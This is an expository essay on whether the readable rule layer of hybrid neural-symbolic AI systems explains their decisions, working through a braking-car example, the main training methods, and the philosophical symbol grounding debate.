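# Symbol grounding and the opacity of hybrid neural-symbolic AI

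## How does a hybrid system get from an image to a decision?

Hybrid neural-symbolic systems, often called neuro-symbolic or neurosymbolic AI, combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Neural networks learn from examples to recognise things in images, sound or text, but what they learn is stored as numerical weights that nobody can read as a reason. Symbolic programs apply explicit rules that a person can write, check and amend, but they can do little with raw pixels. A hybrid system therefore uses a network to interpret the pixels and rules to reason about what the network recognises. People build such systems to reduce the training data they need and to keep outputs within safety constraints. They also hope to be able to explain a system's decisions afterwards. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that explicit links from the outputs of perception to a body of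 symbolic knowledge permit "traceability and auditing" of a system's decisions, and that these audit trails help with regulatory compliance.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The example simplifies BDD-OIA, a driving dataset built from dashcam images. The system has two variables, "pedestrian" and "red light", each representing whether that thing is present in the image. A named variable that the rules use is called a symbol, or in many papers a "concept". A neural network, called the perception module or concept extractor, takes in the image and assigns a value to every symbol. The rule layer, or inference layer, receives only those values, not the image, and derives the answer, stop or go, from them.

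Suppose the car brakes and an engineer wants to know why. She can look up that "red light" was true, that "pedestrian" was false, and that a red light is enough to trigger braking under the rule. This record of the symbols and rules that led to an answer is the rule trace, and anyone who can read the rule can check it. To find out why "red light" was true, she can only look at the network. Even the small network that classifies handwritten digits in *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) has 44,000 parameters, and nobody learns from their values why a certain scribble counted as a 3. A process is opaque when people cannot follow its steps in terms they understand, which is true of the perception module but not of the rule layer.

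### From probabilities to an answer

A perception module seldom outputs a clean true or false. In the example of Marconato and colleagues it gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 for one image. (It also gives 0.1 to "green light", which the stopping rule does not use.) The rule, however, is about true and false. Probabilistic systems bridge the gap by going through every combination of symbol values, applying the rules to each as if it were certain, and adding up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to the same answer:

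$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}[\,c \text{ yields } y \text{ under the rules}\,]\; P(c \mid x)$$

Here x is the image, y the answer and c a combination of symbol values; the bracket counts as 1 when the combination yields the answer and as 0 when it does not. The general version divides by a constant so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. In the driving case that constant is 1, because every combination yields exactly one answer. If the two symbols are independent given the image, the probability of a combination is a simple product, and two symbols make four combinations:

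| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92. A shorter way to get this is to subtract from 1 the probability of the only case in which the car may go on: P(stop) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

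The table is also a rule trace, and it is more informative than "red light, therefore stop". The combination of a red light and no pedestrian contributes 0.72 of the 0.92, while a pedestrian without a red light contributes 0.02. An engineer can see from this that the car would probably have driven on without the red light. The calculation takes the 0.9 and the 0.2 as given, so its result would be the same even if the image showed no traffic light.

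Treating the symbols as independent is a convenience. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that symbols must be independent among the field's common misunderstandings, and points to models in which symbolic variables depend on one another directly. The computation needed for the sum is harder to avoid, because each further yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of combinations, and thirty symbols make more than a billion. Practical systems therefore translate the rules in advance into a compact circuit that reuses calculations across combinations. This often makes the sum manageable, though in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially.

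### Four ways to use the rules

The formula describes how the system makes a decision once its perception module works. The rules also help train that module, because they connect the symbols to answers that people can label. Research on wrongly learned symbols has concentrated on four methods, which differ in how they use the rules during training and in whether the system still uses the rules afterward. The second difference matters more to anyone who wants an explanation of a decision.

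DeepProbLog is the closest to the formula. Manhaeve and colleagues built it on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities. A ProbLog program might assign probability 0.1 to a burglary, 0.2 to an earthquake, and 0.5 to Mary hearing the alarm. Given the rules that either event sets off the alarm and that Mary calls if she hears it, the program computes the probability of a call as 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. In ProbLog, a programmer typically writes these probabilities by hand or fits them to data. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a kind of fact whose probability a neural network computes from an input.

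To work out whether the car should stop, the system first collects the rules and facts the question depends on, running the network on the image whenever it meets a neural predicate. It then rewrites these as one logical formula (stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian), compiles the formula into a diagram of "and" and "or" nodes, and works through the diagram from the bottom up, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". The number at the top is the probability that the car should stop.

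Training sends information back along the same path. If the label for the image is "stop", the system calculates how much P(stop) would change with a small change in each symbol's probability, and ordinary neural network training uses the results to adjust the weights. For the car, P(stop) rises by 0.8 per unit increase in the probability of "red light", since 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and by only 0.1 per unit increase in that of "pedestrian". The label "stop" therefore pushes the probability of "red light" upwards eight times as strongly as that of "pedestrian", whatever the image shows. Manhaeve and colleagues work through a game of the same form, in which a player wins if either of two coins shows heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. With the coins' probabilities of heads at 0.9 and 0.2, the corresponding rates are 0.4 and 0.05, again a ratio of eight to one. The rules give the network a measure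 of how much each symbol would help to reach the label, but they have no access to the image. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logical and neural sides each treat "the other as a black box".

After training, DeepProbLog uses the same four steps to reach a decision. The rules produce the answer, any answer that contradicts them gets probability zero, and the trace records the actual computation.

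Abductive learning also uses the rules in the decision, but it trains the network differently. Abduction is reasoning from a conclusion back to what would account for it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) used it to find and correct wrong outputs of a perception module, and *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the current training loop. The network predicts symbols, and the rule layer checks whether they entail the labelled answer. If they do not, the rule layer lists every combination that would and picks the one to which the network assigns the highest probability. The network then trains on that combination as if it were correct, and the loop repeats.

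Suppose, early in training, that the module gives "red light" a probability of 0.4 and "pedestrian" 0.3 for an image labelled "stop". The most probable combination is that neither is present, which means "go" under the rule. Three other combinations would explain the label: a red light alone (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28), a pedestrian alone (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), or both (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). The method chooses the most probable of these, a red light alone. If the image showed someone crossing on a green light, the network has learned something false and is slightly more likely to make the same mistake in the next round.

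Two symbols allow few candidate readings, but four can allow many. Hu and colleagues give the case of four digit images that form two two-digit numbers with the sum 86. The images show 13 and 73, but 87 pairs fit, from 0 and 86 to 86 and 0. They describe a vicious cycle in which a bad choice leads to further errors, and they introduce the rules in stages to keep the list of candidates short. Sometimes part of the rule is unknown as well. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes three digit images that form an equation whose operation the system has to find. If the module reads them as 3, 5 and 8, addition fits. If no operation fits, at least one reading must be wrong, and a heuristic picks the likely errors. At decision time there is no label to reason back from, so in abductive learning the module predicts the symbols and the rules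 derive the answer from them. This leaves a trace that an engineer can read, as with DeepProbLog.

It is less clear what the numbers mean in Logic Tensor Networks. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on those degrees, an approach known as fuzzy logic. With the usual product-based operators, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The car's rule gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same number as before, but only because the rule is so simple. For the redundant rule "red light or red light", fuzzy logic returns 0.99, while the probability is still 0.9. Training adjusts the network to make the rules and the labelled answers as true as possible. Marconato and colleagues note that two rules that are equivalent in ordinary logic can turn into different functions, and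 so give the network different things to learn.

Whether the rules then take part in a decision depends on how the trained system is used. In the use that Marconato and colleagues describe, the system first settles on the most probable symbols (red light yes, pedestrian no) and then selects the answer that best satisfies the rules given those symbols, which leaves a trace. Badreddine and colleagues, however, train a network to sort crabs by colour and sex, with a rule that no crab is both blue and orange. To test it, they accept every label that the network scores above 0.5. The rule shaped the network during training but plays no part in classifying a new crab, so nothing then prevents the crab from being labelled both blue and orange.

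The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes this to its end. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and the semantic loss is a penalty for breaking the rules. In the version that matters here, one network outputs both the symbols and an answer of its own. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum that DeepProbLog uses. If the label is "stop", the module's 0.9 and 0.2 incur −ln 0.92, about 0.08. If the label is "go", they incur −ln 0.08, about 2.5, and training will push both probabilities down. A second, ordinary loss trains the network's own answer to match the label. (The method also needs simpler rules. As *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out, it is confined to propositional logic, which deals in a fixed list of true-or-false statements, while DeepProbLog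 permits rules with variables, such as "stop for any object that is a pedestrian".)

The trained network outputs its answer without consulting the knowledge, which Marconato and colleagues say "plays no role during inference". This saves time, and it saves memory because the developer can discard the compiled circuit after training. However, the network can give "red light" a probability of 0.95 and still answer "go" for the same image. Even a network that never broke a rule in training may break one on a new image.

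A system that relies on the semantic loss alone also leaves no trace of reasoning to read. Its symbols can be inspected, but the network did not derive its answer from them. An engineer could apply the rules to the symbols afterwards and find that they lead to the same answer. That would be reassuring, but it would not establish that the network reached its answer that way. The whole path from image to answer is as hard to follow as in any other network. Marra and colleagues count this as a reason to keep the rules explicit instead of using them only in a training objective. The dispute over readable rules therefore concerns the systems that still use the rules when they make a decision, which are DeepProbLog, abductive learning and some uses of Logic Tensor Networks.

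### Learning symbols from answers

All four methods need labelled examples, and people usually label only the final answer. They could also mark whether each dashcam image shows a red light and whether it shows a pedestrian, then train the network directly on those marks, which is called symbol supervision. According to Marconato and colleagues, most projects go without it because such annotations are expensive. Labelling one answer per image is cheap, and the answers may come with the data, since a recording of a human driver already contains the moments when the car stopped. A rule book with thirty symbols would require thirty more judgements per image.

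Developers have also presented the omission as a strength. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 came with the number 8. The digits are latent variables, meaning that they are not observed in training and the system has to infer them from their effect on the answer. They then used the resulting digit classifier for sums of longer numbers without further training.

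Symbols learned indirectly like this can be correct. In another of their experiments, the system learned to predict the outcome of a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls. It was trained only on each game's input and whether the game was won or lost. Images of handwritten digits stood in for the coin, with even digits for heads and odd digits for tails. After 256 training games, the system predicted all 64 test games correctly. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that both the coins and the colours were classified as intended.

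A hybrid system's predictions alone can't show whether its symbols have their intended meaning. Answer accuracy, often reported as label accuracy, is the share of final answers that are right. Symbol accuracy, or concept accuracy, is the share of symbol values that match the intended meaning. For example, a pedestrian is crossing while the light is green, but the module outputs "red light" true and "pedestrian" false, and the car stops. The answer is right and both symbols are wrong, so the system scores 100% on answer accuracy and 0% on symbol accuracy for this image. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a wrong assignment of symbols that still yields right answers under the rules.

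Many of the figures researchers have used to promote hybrid systems measure answer accuracy. Badreddine and colleagues compared Logic Tensor Networks with a plain neural network on sums of digit images. With 3,000 training pairs, the plain network got 70.6 per cent of the sums right and the hybrid 93.5 per cent. For two-digit numbers, with 1,500 examples, the figures were 2.1 and 88.2 per cent. These results are somewhat inflated for both systems because the researchers averaged the best ten of fifteen runs, having found that the hybrid got stuck at the start in about one run in five. But that selection cannot explain so large an advantage, so the results are good evidence that rules help a network get sums right from few examples. They are weaker evidence that it reads the digits correctly, because a sum of 9 counts as correct whether the module read 4 and 5 or 3 and 6. To measure symbol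 accuracy, someone has to label the true values of the symbols in at least a test set, which is part of the labour that training on answers was meant to save. Those labels already exist for handwritten digits but may not for a new set of dashcam images.

Marra and colleagues, who favour explicit rules, grant that a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols. The stronger claim examined here is that a readable rule layer explains a decision only if the perception module has assigned the symbols correctly. On this view, the rules only move the neural network's opacity to the step where the image is turned into symbols such as "pedestrian" or "red light".

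## What did the symbol grounding debate ask, and which part of it matters for explanation?

The symbol grounding debate was at first about purely symbolic programs, which had rules and symbols but no neural network. It started from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rule book. Strings of Chinese characters come in, he looks up their shapes, and he sends out the strings the rules prescribe. A Chinese speaker outside cannot tell his replies from a native speaker's. Searle would be doing everything that a computer running the same rules does, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

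Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned this into a question about the symbols themselves. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or states of a computer, that a machine combines by explicit rules. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, yet people can consistently interpret the whole system as being about something. That interpretation comes from the people. A braking program would run exactly the same way if its programmer had called the symbol "xq7" instead of "red light", and its printout means something only to a reader who knows English. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system and not just to its readers.

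Harnad's own illustration is a person trying to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains characters using other characters, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because cryptologists in a similar position have deciphered ancient languages. But they already had a first language and experience of the world to guess from. A purely symbolic program is in the position of a learner with no language at all. Harnad thought the task impossible for such a learner, and added that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary.

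Defenders of symbolic programs replied that it is enough to connect the symbols to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad answered that this treats most of the problem as a detail. Picking out the horses in a camera's images is hard, and a theory that leaves this job to peripheral devices does not explain how "horse" comes to be about horses.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

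Harnad's proposal starts from people's ability to discriminate, which means judging whether and how much two things differ, and to identify, which means giving one name to a class of things. He suggested that discrimination uses iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns objects cast on the senses, such as the shapes of horses on a retina. Superimposing one copy on another shows how much they differ. These copies can't support naming, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, so they don't mark the boundary between horses and mules. Naming requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a class from things the system might confuse with them. The name "horse" is then connected to the output of a detector that identifies horses by such features.

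A stock of such names is still only a list. The system gets further when it can combine them. Suppose it has learned to detect horses and, separately, to detect stripes. It can then acquire a new symbol without seeing a single example:

"zebra" = "horse" and "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight from this definition, and "zebra" inherits its link to the world from the two simpler words. Harnad believed that the rest of a language's vocabulary could be built up this way, given some set of directly grounded names and a few logical words such as "not" and "all". He proposed neural networks as the detectors. The network receives icons and feedback on their correct names, and it adjusts its weights until the features it relies on sort the examples correctly.

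This is a hybrid neural-symbolic system with the same structure as the braking car. The upper part is readable. The system labelled the animal a zebra because it detected a horse and stripes, and anyone can check or dispute that definition. The lower part is learned, and the definition gives no information about what the horse detector responds to. Harnad wrote that the learned features resolve the confusion only "provisionally", for the alternatives the network has encountered so far. If a network has seen horses only alongside stones and fish, four legs are enough to tell the horses apart, and the detector may learn to respond to legs alone. The system would then label a tiger a zebra, with "horse and stripes" as the explanation. The definition is correct and the system has applied it correctly, but the explanation is false because the horse detector, which nobody can read, has wrongly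 classified the tiger as a horse.

Harnad recognized that the features people first use to identify something can be wrong. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people use "gold" to name a shiny yellow metal and later come across fool's gold. They then need better features, but in Harnad's view "gold" was always the right word for what they were trying to pick out. They can correct themselves because their first features only approximated what they were looking for. A perception module has no target beyond its training signal, so any correction has to come from the people who train it.

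Harnad's design differs from present systems in that the detectors were meant to keep constraining how the system handled its symbols. He did not want a self-contained symbolic module attached to a perceptual one. The rule layer of the braking car is such a module, since it receives only the symbol values. That separation makes the rules easy to read, but it also means that if the detector labels a tiger "horse", the rules treat it as a horse unless another symbol contradicts the label.

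A program can be readable at every level, but only if it doesn't have to perceive anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that followed English commands to move virtual blocks. Its programmer was able to fix what "red" and "block" correspond to because the blocks existed only inside the computer.

### Who supplies the meaning?

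Harnad's network learns names from feedback that somebody has to provide. Taddeo and Floridi objected to this in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). They proposed the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition, which says that a machine has grounded its symbols only if nobody built meanings into it beforehand or supplied them from outside afterwards. The machine may have sensors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as none of these already contains meanings.

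To test Harnad's design, Taddeo and Floridi imagined PERC, an agent with a camera and neural networks, and asked where it would get a category such as "quadruped animal". If people train the network on correct answers, the category comes from them. If the network looks for patterns without correct answers, people still choose its built-in biases and check whether the groupings it finds make sense. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight strategies for grounding symbols and concluded that all eight break the condition, though they allowed that the strategies might still work in actual machines.

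Two of their examples matter for explanation whether or not one accepts the condition. Kismet, a robotic head at MIT, learned the word "green" from a trainer who showed it a green object, said the word, hid the object, and brought it back once Kismet made a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi argue that for Kismet "green" was a proper name for that one object, much as a black dog may be called Blackie, and didn't refer to the colour. They similarly question why PERC, if it uses a particular white horse as its model for all horses, would count the four legs as relevant and not the whiteness. In both cases, the machine can use the symbol correctly in every training trial while the symbol's name suggests to people a property that the machine never learned.

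Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, shared the worry about outside help and thought that robotics had overcome it. He calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier working on sensor data, for deciding which objects it applies to. By that standard, robots have had grounded symbols since Shakey, a machine from the early 1970s that could go to the next room on command and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Shakey's programmers had worked out which sensor readings should count as "big" or "pyramid". Steels thought that training on labelled examples changes less than it seems to, because people still select the examples and take the concepts from their own language, so "the semantics are still coming from us humans".

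Steels's solution was to let machines develop their own words by playing language games, including a guessing game about colours. As he describes communication, the speaker picks an object, finds a concept that applies to it, and says the word it associates with that concept. The listener applies the concept it associates with the word to work out which object the speaker means. Feedback on failures gradually aligns the two sets of associations. Steels offers the agents' increasing success in the games as the objective test of his claim.

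Others were less sure that the problem was solved. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* finds the largest gap between symbols that point to things and symbols that relate to other symbols, which is roughly the step from "horse" to "zebra". In a hybrid system with hand-written rules, people take that step for the machine. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objected that the programmers decide what counts as success in a language game, so a standard still comes from outside. He added that the games may model what communication does, but modeling a process does not produce its results.

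Müller also criticized the Z condition, which he thought nothing could satisfy. Floridi's own later proposal equates a symbol's first meaning with the internal state that accompanies an action, such as following a wall. If the wall-following device has goals, something must have given it those goals. If it has none, nothing it does is a success or a failure, and it has no more use for symbols than a sunflower turning to the light. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, had already found a similar dilemma in the theory that the mind is a computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, it had meaning from the start, and if it computes over meaningless ones, it lacks the mental processes that could give them meaning.

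He therefore asked which grounding problem is worth trying to solve. His "hard problem" is how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which he ties to the problem of conscious experience. His "easy problem" is how to explain and reproduce what meaning does in an agent's behaviour, and he considered only this one urgent. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's original problem ill-posed because it starts from the symbols of computer programs.

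Anyone who wants to explain a decision has a further reason to set aside the Z condition, because it forbids humans from supplying the meanings of a system's symbols. An engineer who reads "red light" in a rule trace relies on the ordinary human meaning of those words, so it helps if humans supplied that meaning. Robots that coin their own colour words come closer to meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition, but the engineer could not use a trace written in those words until someone had translated it.

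### Which object does the symbol refer to?

Roboticists had a narrower and more pressing problem, because their robots had to act on the right objects. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, used the name anchoring for the task of linking a robot's symbol for an object to the sensor readings that come from that object, and maintaining the link over time. Anchoring concerns individual objects, such as the one a robot's planner labels "cup-22", rather than general words such as "blue". Every robot with a symbolic planner has to solve this problem somehow, but engineers typically did so afresh for each system, and the solution "was hidden in the code", as Saffiotti (2004) put it in *Perceptual Anchoring*.

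*A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, by Coradeschi and Loutfi, describes a framework that makes the link between words and measurements explicit. One component states which measured values go with which word, so that "green", for example, corresponds to certain values of colour. The robot also keeps a record of each object, called an anchor, with a name, a symbolic description and the latest measurements. In the paper's example, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrols a corridor and finds green rubbish bins that look alike. It sniffs one and stores the smell, ethanol, in that bin's anchor. As the robot moves, the camera image of the bin changes, but the software attaches each new image to the same anchor, which still holds the smell. If somebody takes a bin away, its anchor loses "life" when the robot fails to see the bin where it expects to, and the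 software eventually deletes the anchor.

An engineer can see from such a record which bin the robot meant, when it smelled of ethanol, and whether the robot had checked every property in a request. The last point matters because the software also accepts partial matches, in which some properties are still unobserved. A symbol alone does not show this kind of detail. For example, a car may brake for a "red light" that is in the scene but belongs to another lane, and the symbol would not reveal the mistake. However, anchoring does not explain how the detector reaches its output. The corridor robot's camera component had been trained to detect rubbish bins, and the anchor records that the robot identified something as a bin, but not what in the image led it to do so.

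### Three questions about one symbol

Part of the trouble in this debate is that people use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five, which they illustrate with a representation of a dog:

| Kind of grounding | What the representation of a dog connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
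| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of the same concept |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a knowledge base |

They class Harnad's proposal as sensorimotor grounding and argue that it doesn't connect symbols to the world. Icons and categories are themselves representations inside the system, so linking "horse" to them doesn't explain what makes them about horses. They argue that only referential grounding explains this. The criticism is a little hard on Harnad, who did say that a causal chain runs from the horse through its image on the senses to the changes that experience leaves behind. But he didn't explain how such a chain can carry meaning.

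Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of representation from recent philosophy of mind. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke represents fire only for a system that uses it as a sign of fire. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which a mere correlation is not. An internal state can be wrong once evolution or learning has given it a function. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they activate when there is no edge.

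On this account, training gave the car's symbol "red light" its function. If the only labels were "stop" and "go", that function was to help produce the correct label. The name a programmer gave the symbol cannot determine whether its function also includes detecting red lights.

There are three separate questions about this symbol. Does it mean anything to the car? Does it track some property of the scene, so that it is active when the property is present and inactive when it is absent? Is that property a red traffic light, as the name suggests? Suppose the symbol perfectly tracks whether the car ahead has its brake lights on. In dense traffic the car stops sensibly, but a trace containing the words "red light" misleads the engineer, who will expect the car to stop at a red light even when no car is ahead. If she renames the symbol "car ahead braking", the same trace becomes a good explanation,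 although nothing in the machine has changed. If the symbol instead switched on and off at random, no name would make the trace a good explanation. She can reach both conclusions without finding out whether the symbol means anything to the car.

The claim that readable rules explain a decision only if the perception module assigned the symbols correctly therefore rests on whether each symbol tracks a property and whether that property is the one the symbol names. Similarly, a thermometer doesn't understand its reading, but "she gave him paracetamol because his temperature was 39.5" is a fine explanation as long as the thermometer works and what it measured was his temperature.

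Symbol accuracy tests tracking and naming together, so a low score does not show which has failed. A symbol that reliably follows brake lights under the wrong name and one that fluctuates at random may both disagree with the labels. An engineer can fix the first symbol by renaming it, but she has to retrain the second.

### Does it matter what a symbol means to the machine?

Some participants were less willing to drop the question of whether symbols mean anything to the machine, and Harnad gives their best argument. If the meaning is all in readers' heads, readers will attribute too much of it to the program. He describes programs that report what is happening in a scene and answer questions about it, but turn out to lack the knowledge that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. Because the words were familiar, the programmer had seen knowledge where there was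 none. Harnad suggested, not entirely seriously, that researchers train their computers in Chinese code to avoid reading too much into the output.

The warning applies to rule traces. An engineer who reads "pedestrian" draws on everything she knows about pedestrians, including that some are small children, some use wheelchairs, and some may be half hidden behind a van. The perception module may have learned none of this. If the word meant something to the machine, it would presumably have this knowledge and so apply the symbol correctly even in situations nobody had thought to test.

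That is a good reason to want machines with more knowledge. For explanation, though, the question is still how well the symbol tracks pedestrians in unusual situations, which people can investigate with pictures of wheelchairs and vans. Harnad's position is compatible with this. In a footnote, he wrote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that if a program performs well without intrinsic meaning, there is no reason to demand any, although he expected grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision. His test for a grounded system is also largely behavioural. The system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe what its symbols refer to, and he conceded that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning.

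Another argument draws on Müller's point that meaning requires a standard of right and wrong use. Even if "red light" means nothing to the car, the people who named the symbol and rely on it have a standard that makes it a mistake for the symbol to be active at a green light. An explanation addressed to them succeeds or fails by that standard, even though the standard comes from outside the machine and so would not satisfy Taddeo and Floridi.

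*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) restates the symbol grounding problem for language models as the problem of how their outputs can come to have meaning. Harnad still considers these models ungrounded. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he describes a language model as a super-dictionary that can ground words only indirectly, for people whose own words are already grounded. He thereby concedes a lot about explanation, because an ungrounded dictionary can still inform a reader if its entries are right.

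The other side's remaining argument rests on the idea of a reason. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian acts on a belief about that pedestrian, and when asked why she braked, she reports the belief. If symbols mean nothing to the car, it has no such belief, and even a trace with flawless symbols describes a mechanism and not the car's reasons. The problem that Searle and Harnad raised therefore matters to anyone who wants reasons in that sense, but not to an engineer who wants to know whether the car would have driven on without the red light.

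## What does a readable rule trace explain, and what does it leave out?

An engineer who asks whether the car would have driven on without the red light can look for the answer in the rule trace. Whether she can rely on what she finds there depends on the perception module, according to this argument:

1. The rule layer receives symbols and never the image.
2. Its trace therefore gives a true reason about the scene only if the symbols are true of the scene.
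3. The symbols come from a neural network that nobody can read.
4. So the trace explains the decision only on condition that the grounding is correct.

By design, the rules never use the image directly. Marconato and colleagues point out that nobody can write by hand the function that leads from pixels to "pedestrian", so people write the rules in terms of symbols and use a network to get the symbols from the image. Two images with the same symbol values therefore get the same trace, even if one shows a traffic light and the other a red umbrella.

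### A valid trace that is false of the road

The image with 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian" might actually show a woman crossing while the light is green. The rule layer would still compute 0.92 for "stop", and the car would be right to brake. Marconato and colleagues describe a case like this and call the resulting explanation misleading. The trace contains a probable red light, probably no pedestrian, and a rule that a red light is enough reason to stop. The conclusion is correct and follows from the premises, so the inference is valid, but it is not sound because both premises about the road are false.

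Suppose the engineer overrides the module and sets "red light" to 0. With "pedestrian" still at 0.2, the probability of "stop" drops to 0.2 and the car drives on, as the trace led her to expect. Now suppose she restores the module and edits the woman out of the image. The trace gives her no reason to expect much change, because a pedestrian without a red light contributes only 0.02 of the 0.92. But if the module was responding to the woman when it activated "red light", the value of that symbol also drops, and the car drives on. In that case, the trace correctly predicted the effect of changing a symbol but not the effect of changing the image.

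People use the word "explain" in two senses. A rule trace explains the computation because it shows how the answer followed from the symbols, even when every symbol is wrong. It can also show which things on the road made the car stop, but only if the symbols are right. Someone looking for a bug in the rules, such as an "and" where the law requires an "or", needs only the first kind of explanation, while a crash investigator or a passenger wants the second.

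Much of the apparent disagreement about hybrid systems comes from this ambiguity. Marra and colleagues attach two conditions to their statement that such systems can typically count as "interpretable by design", which on its own sounds like a rejection of the argument. The reasoning must stay within limited complexity, and the symbols must mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. They also concede that a trace does not explain how the network produced its symbols. Marconato and colleagues, who study wrongly learned symbols, also make interpretability depend on correct grounding. The two groups differ in emphasis, but neither claims that a trace alone explains what the car did on the road.

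The condition about complexity limits even the explanation of the computation. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano), a review of 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, warns that symbolic form does not guarantee that people will understand an explanation. Whether they do depends on its length, layout, grouping and the names it uses. The braking rule has four combinations of symbol values, which fit in a small table, but a complete record of the sum for thirty symbols would be as useless to a reader as a list of network weights.

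### Which symbols have to be true?

The requirement that the symbols be true of the scene is too strict if taken literally. Suppose the light is red and a man is crossing, and the module detects the light but misses the man. "Red light, therefore stop" is still a true reason for stopping, because one true symbol is enough for that answer. The trace is incomplete, though, and the engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that the road was empty. By contrast, the car may go only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the reason for going is true only if the module is right about both.

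In another respect, the requirement is too lenient. Suppose the light is red, but the module activates "red light" because of a red shop sign next to the light. The symbol is true of the scene only by luck, though the inference from it is sound. The car would have stopped because of the sign even if the light had been green, so the trace gives the wrong reason for the stop.

Correct grounding rules out such luck because it requires the symbol to be active exactly when a red light is present, in this scene and in others. A single trace cannot establish this, because it covers only one image. The engineer can see from the dashcam picture that the light was red, but to find out whether the module responded to the light, she needs other pictures, including some of red signs beside green lights.

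### Does it matter that nobody can read the network?

Even a purely symbolic program's explanation depends on the truth of its inputs. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis. Doctors typed in the findings, and if a doctor entered a wrong one, MYCIN's chain of rules was valid but rested on a false input, as the car's did. A colleague could, however, ask the doctor why she had recorded that finding, and she could point to a culture or a chart. In the braking car, a large network supplies the symbols, and nobody can question it in that way. The argument is therefore weaker when a symbol comes from a source that is easier to inspect, as "speed above 50" would if it came from the speedometer.

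In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies of hybrid systems by whether people can read what passes between the neural network and the symbolic part, and whether they can follow how the system then reaches its decision.

| Explainability | What passes between network and rules | How the system decides | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | unreadable | unreadable | 74 |
| Medium-low | partly readable | partly readable | 110 |
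| Medium | at least one of the two fully readable | | 3 |
| Medium-high | fully readable | fully readable | 1 |
| High | both parts share one readable form | fully readable | 3 |

The two lowest groups contain 184 of the 191 studies (96 per cent). One system in the lowest group recognises digits or shapes and then applies explicit logical rules to them, much as the braking car does. Zhang and Sheng concede that its reasoning is explicit but rate it low because its concepts depend on network weights that nobody can inspect.

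Zhang and Sheng give their highest rating to logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to a part of a logical formula, so that people can read the network itself as logic. Another system in the survey uses the same design to match names in a text to entries in a knowledge base. Its reasoner is just as readable, but they rate the system only medium because a deep network first extracts features from the text. In the one study rated medium-high, the system plays text games, and a parser turns sentences into logical facts by steps that Zhang and Sheng consider explicit.

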